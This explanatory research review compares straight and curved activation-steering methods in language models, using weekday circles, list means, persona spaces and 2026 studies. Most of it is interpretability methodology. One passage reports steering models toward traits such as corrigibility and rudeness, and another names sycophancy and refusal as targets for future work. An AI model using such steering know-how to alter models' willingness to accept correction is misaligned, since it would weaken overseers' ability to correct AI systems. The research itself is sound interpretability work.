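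They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. The distance between two outputs *p* and *q* is the Hellinger distance,

‖√*p* − √*q*‖ / √2.

The weekday outputs also form a loop, because when the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the remaining probability to nearby days such as Thursday and Saturday.

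Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between activations matched them less well. To test steering, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, along either the curve or a straight line. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words were sometimes more probable than any single day.

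They measured how unnatural a path was by calculating, at each step, the distance from the model's output *p* to the nearest point *q* on the output curve,

−log Σ √(*pᵢqᵢ*),

and adding up the results. The distance is zero if the two outputs are identical. For example, an output split equally between Monday and Thursday is 0.46 away from one that gives 80% to Monday and 10% to each of its neighbours.

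| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Unnaturalness of curved paths | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Unnaturalness of straight paths | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

The seven days are probably arranged somewhere between a perfect circle and a set of points all equally far from one another, with a circle in the two main dimensions that also bends through others. A perfect circle wouldn't explain the jumps, because the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes nearest to Tuesday and then Wednesday, so those days should still appear along the way, only with lower probability. If all seven days were equally far apart, the midpoint would be closer to Monday and Thursday than to any other day, and the probability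 would jump from one to the other.

Wurgaft and colleagues also searched in reverse for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The search started from a straight line but ended closer to the activation curve. For weekdays, the paths it found matched the activation curve with an *R*² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

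The approach also works with two properties at once. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model the sequence of words from a long random walk across it, from which the model learned which words were neighbours. They then fitted a curved surface to the activations. Moving the activations along one axis of this surface changed the model's apparent position on the grid horizontally and hardly changed it vertically.

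### What the comparison leaves open

Steering along the curve changed only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while steering in a straight line replaced the entire activation with a mixture of averages. This replacement removes everything specific to the prompt, so some of the unnatural output may come from that loss rather than from the shape of the path.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tested straight and curved paths within the same 64 components, using the instruction-tuned version of the model. For weekdays, the unnaturalness scores were almost identical, at 0.1014 for straight paths and 0.1011 for curved ones, and neither kind was consistently better on the other three tasks. But the steering was too weak for this to refute the earlier result. At the end of either path, the intended day had a probability of only 5%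 on average, and an edit that barely changes the output will get a similar score whatever path it takes.

The earlier experiment also steered activations in layers near the output, where they already contain most of the model's upcoming answer. Close agreement between activations and outputs is less surprising there than it would be in the early layers.

A second experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues used a small network that predicts video frames of a car climbing a hill. Straight paths between two positions produced frames in which the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous, while curved paths produced frames in which it moved smoothly uphill. These frames are good evidence that a straight step can end at an unusable point. The 0.99 correlation between the two sets of distances is weaker evidence, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position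 from the activations themselves.

The choice of path matters for partial changes and for reaching values between the known ones, but it may not matter for a full change from Monday to Thursday, since both paths end at Thursday's average.

### Changing a mean without changing the spread

Partial changes are easier to judge when every intermediate value has a clear meaning. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 and a mean between 300 and 700. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. The activations for different means lay along a smooth curve.

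To raise the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500, the researchers added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. The mean moved as intended, but the predictions became much more spread out. Moving along a curve fitted through the average activations for intermediate means kept the spread much closer to 100.

The distortion is easy to miss if a test checks only the mean. If the distributions for 300 and 700 each had a standard deviation of 100 and the halfway activation made the model mix them equally, the mean would be 500, as intended, but the standard deviation would be √(100² + 200²), or about 224.

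A wide spread can also occur naturally, though. When the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's own predictions also spread out, and they narrowed again only after about 300 more numbers. The straight path may resemble this kind of real uncertainty. The wide spread is an error only if the aim was to change the mean and keep the spread fixed.

Linear probes could still read the mean. A set of probes for nine values was 87% accurate at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 was less accurate on other pairs of neighbouring means the further those pairs were from 300 and 350. The first premise can therefore hold everywhere while the fourth holds only locally. The fifth premise also failed, since adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation didn't reproduce the activations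 when both varied.

### How the benefit depends on curvature

A tangent step of length *s* has an error of about *s*²/(2*r*), which suggests that curved methods should help most when *s* is large compared with the radius *r*. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial data. It placed two groups of points on patches of a sphere in a 512-dimensional space and shrank the sphere to increase its curvature.

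One method extends each activation with products of its coordinates, takes a straight step in this larger space, and then finds an activation that approximately matches the result. Products can make curved shapes flat. For example, the circle *x*² + *y*² = 1 becomes a straight line if you plot *y*² against *x*².

On spheres with a radius above 5, the curved method did about as well as ordinary steering, which moves points in straight steps. When the radius was below about 1.25, straight steps pushed the points far off the surface. On the smallest spheres, the curved method stayed about three times closer to the surface than ordinary steering did.

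The results for real models were mixed. Raval and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini towards eight traits each. The curved method had the larger effect in ten of the 16 cases, the linear method had the larger effect in five, and they tied in one. The curved method's biggest advantage was for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Phi, where it raised the probability of the intended answer by 93 percentage points, compared with 2 for the linear method. Its biggest shortfall was for rudeness in Llama, where it raised the score by 26 points, compared with 86 for the linear method.

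To show that real activations are curved, researchers trained networks to compress activations into a few numbers and restore them. They then divided the shortest distance between two activations along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their compressed versions. They expected this ratio to be near 1 if the space was flat, and often found much higher values. But the ratio also depends on the scale of the compressed numbers. If a network restored activations simply by multiplying those numbers by three, the surface would be flat and the ratio would still be 3.

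### Seven states or a continuous circle

A curve through the average representations of the seven weekdays doesn't prove that the points between them mean anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that language models have seven separate weekday states that happen to form a circle.

Moving the activation around the circle of days in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B changed the model's later activations and outputs very little near each day and rapidly in between. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother change. So the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues found may depend on how close to the output they intervened.

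Gupta and colleagues then looked for something that might fall in the gaps between weekdays. Engels and co-authors had found that mentioning an early hour moves a weekday's activation slightly towards the previous day, and a late hour towards the next. Gupta's team reproduced this shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

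Moving halfway to a neighbouring day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model apparently stores the time of day outside that plane.

Sentences that were uncertain between two days didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved from one of the two days towards the centre of the circle, rather than around it towards the other day.

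Activations may sit in basins, regions where small disturbances have little effect on the output. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) found one basin for English and another for Chinese, and suggests that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. If so, a straight step only needs to end somewhere in the right basin.

The weekday circle may be a special case, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues caution that continuous properties, such as colour, could behave differently. They also note that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a normal activation.

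The model might not use the circle for the arithmetic. According to *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026), another 2026 study found that Llama 3.1 8B solves several cyclic problems by ordinary base-10 addition, using 28 neurons at layer 18.

### Where straight edits are enough

Editing along a curve requires more information than adding a vector. Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the answer to each question and whether the answers form a line or a loop. Nobody has an equivalent list of ordered values for sycophancy or refusal, and the researchers leave such properties to future work.

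Oozeer and colleagues removed the need for labels or an order, though their method still needs a list of possible answer words. They trained a network to re-encode activations so that the distance between two encodings matches the distance between the model's outputs, and then found the shortest path by that measure. On naturalness, the method scored 12 times better than the fitted curve or straight line for weekdays and 2.4 times better for months, but worse than both for letters and ages. It replaced the whole activation, while the other two methods changed only 64 components. Versions of it restricted to those components didn't steer the model at all.

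A yes-or-no property such as wet or dry has only two averages, and the simplest curve through two points is a straight line. Sadeghi and Becker give some evidence that a straight line is enough for truthfulness and sentiment. They predicted how well 14 vectors would steer by assuming that only the part of each vector along the difference of means has any effect, and that the effect is proportional to the length of that part. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00 in all six combinations of property and model, although some were too low.

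Even a circle is linear in one sense, because it lies in a flat plane. Networks trained on clock arithmetic, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes, learn to place number *i* out of *P* at roughly

*r* (cos(2π*i*/*P*), sin(2π*i*/*P*)).

A linear probe can pick out each day on such a circle. Monday's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and at most 0.62 with any other day's, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. A single matrix that rotates the plane by 51.4 degrees turns every day into the next, but adding the same vector to every day cannot do this.

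Rotation may also suit other properties. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that probes in seven language models worked almost as well when all activations had the same length, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. This supports using rotations like those in *ORBIT*, though at high steering strengths a modest increase in length helped the model stay usable.

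Replacing one named day with another may not require a rotation. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of web excerpts ending in a day of the week and swapped in each of the other six. Changing the context mostly shifted the representations of all seven days together and sometimes rescaled the circle they form, but hardly rotated it, so the offset from Monday to Thursday should be similar in most sentences. "Thursday minus Monday" could then be a good edit vector for sentences about Monday, even though no single vector for "three days later" works for every day.

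### Telling curvature from a bad estimate

As with the satellite embeddings, a low cosine between directions estimated in two places could mean that the direction differs between them or that one of the estimates is poor. The split-half control, which compares two estimates from the same place, is again a first check.

Curvature also makes offsets less similar the farther apart their starting points are. On the weekday circle, the cosine between "one day later" offsets is 0.62 for starting points one day apart, −0.22 for two days and −0.90 for three. Noise alone would lower all three about equally. The probes for the mean of a list fit the pattern expected from curvature, since neighbouring values had similar probes and transfer declined steadily with distance.

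Noise can make steering unreliable even in a flat space. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that steering vectors contain a small component to which the model's behaviour is unusually sensitive. Removing it barely changed the vectors (their cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.974), but steering along it alone reversed the intended behaviour in at least 53% of cases in every condition. The fix for this is a better estimate of the vector rather than a curved path.

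The choice of examples can also create the appearance of curvature. Raval and colleagues divided the activations without a trait into clusters and found that each cluster had a different offset to its matched activations with the trait. Some of these differences would appear even with one constant edit vector. If a cluster contains activations that happen to lie far to the left, their partners will on average lie less far left, so the cluster's offset will tilt to the right. Dividing the pairs by topic, or by anything else known before measuring the activations, would avoid this tilt.

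Stretched axes can also look like curvature, but a linear transformation removes the stretching. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tested the two effects separately by comparing activations for about 2,000 personas, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict. They measured how often the distance between activations correctly identified which of two personas behaved more like a third. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary distance was right 62.1% of the time. Rescaling the axes raised this to 64.3%, following the curve without rescaling gave 65.8%, and doing both gave 68.2%. Curvature seems to matter here, but some of the improvement needed only a linear correction.

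A curve drawn through every average will always fit those averages, so a better test is to leave one out. On an ideal weekday circle, with seven evenly spaced days and a radius of 1, the midpoint between Tuesday and Thursday is 0.38 from Wednesday. A curve fitted to the six days other than Wednesday should pass much closer to it. If steering to that part of the curve makes the model answer "Wednesday", the curve has predicted a state that wasn't used to fit it.
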